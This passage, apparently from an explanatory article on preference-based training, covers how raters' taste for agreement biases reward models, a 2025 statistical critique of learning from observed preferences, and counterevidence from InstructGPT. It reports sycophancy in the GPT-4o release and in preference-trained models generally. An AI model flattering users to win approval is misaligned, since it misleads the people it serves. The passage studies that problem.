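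The average difference also matters, because the limit on Z assumes that biases cancel out across responses, while sycophancy has a consistent direction. Shrinking toward zero can weaken a mistaken preference but can't reverse it. Suppose a candid answer is truly 0.5 better than an agreeable one, but users' taste for agreement adds 1 to the agreeable answer's rating. The ratings then favor the agreeable answer by 0.5. Multiplying by Z = 0.5 reduces that advantage to 0.25, while subtracting the bias correctly puts the candid answer ahead by 0.5.

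### The case against learning from observed preferences

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that biases like these are a reason to avoid training models on observed preferences wherever possible. Of the types of error they take from survey research, only random sampling error shrinks with more data. Raters may differ from people who don't give ratings, they may have a habit of agreeing, and their ratings may not capture the quality the developer wants to measure. A model's answers can also change what people prefer later. Rodemann and colleagues favor examining and correcting models after training, or training them on explicit principles, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

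One illustration compares two ways of choosing words from the probabilities of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The first method scored higher on similarity to human writing, and the second scored higher on a measure combining coherence and variety. Human evaluators found the second method's text more coherent in 66% of cases. This is evidence against imitating human writing but a weak argument against learning from preferences, since observed preferences determined which measure was right.

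Rodemann and colleagues also present the opposing view. In InstructGPT and an earlier summarization project, training on preferences improved performance on the intended task and allowed smaller models to compete with larger ones. For developers who mainly want good performance on a well-defined task, these gains may outweigh the biases.

The GPT-4o episode also shows that written guidelines are not enough. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process didn't test whether the model followed them. Rodemann and colleagues accept that explicit assumptions about the population can correct many of the biases they list. An estimate of b² would be one such assumption that would let a developer keep learning from ratings while limiting their weight.
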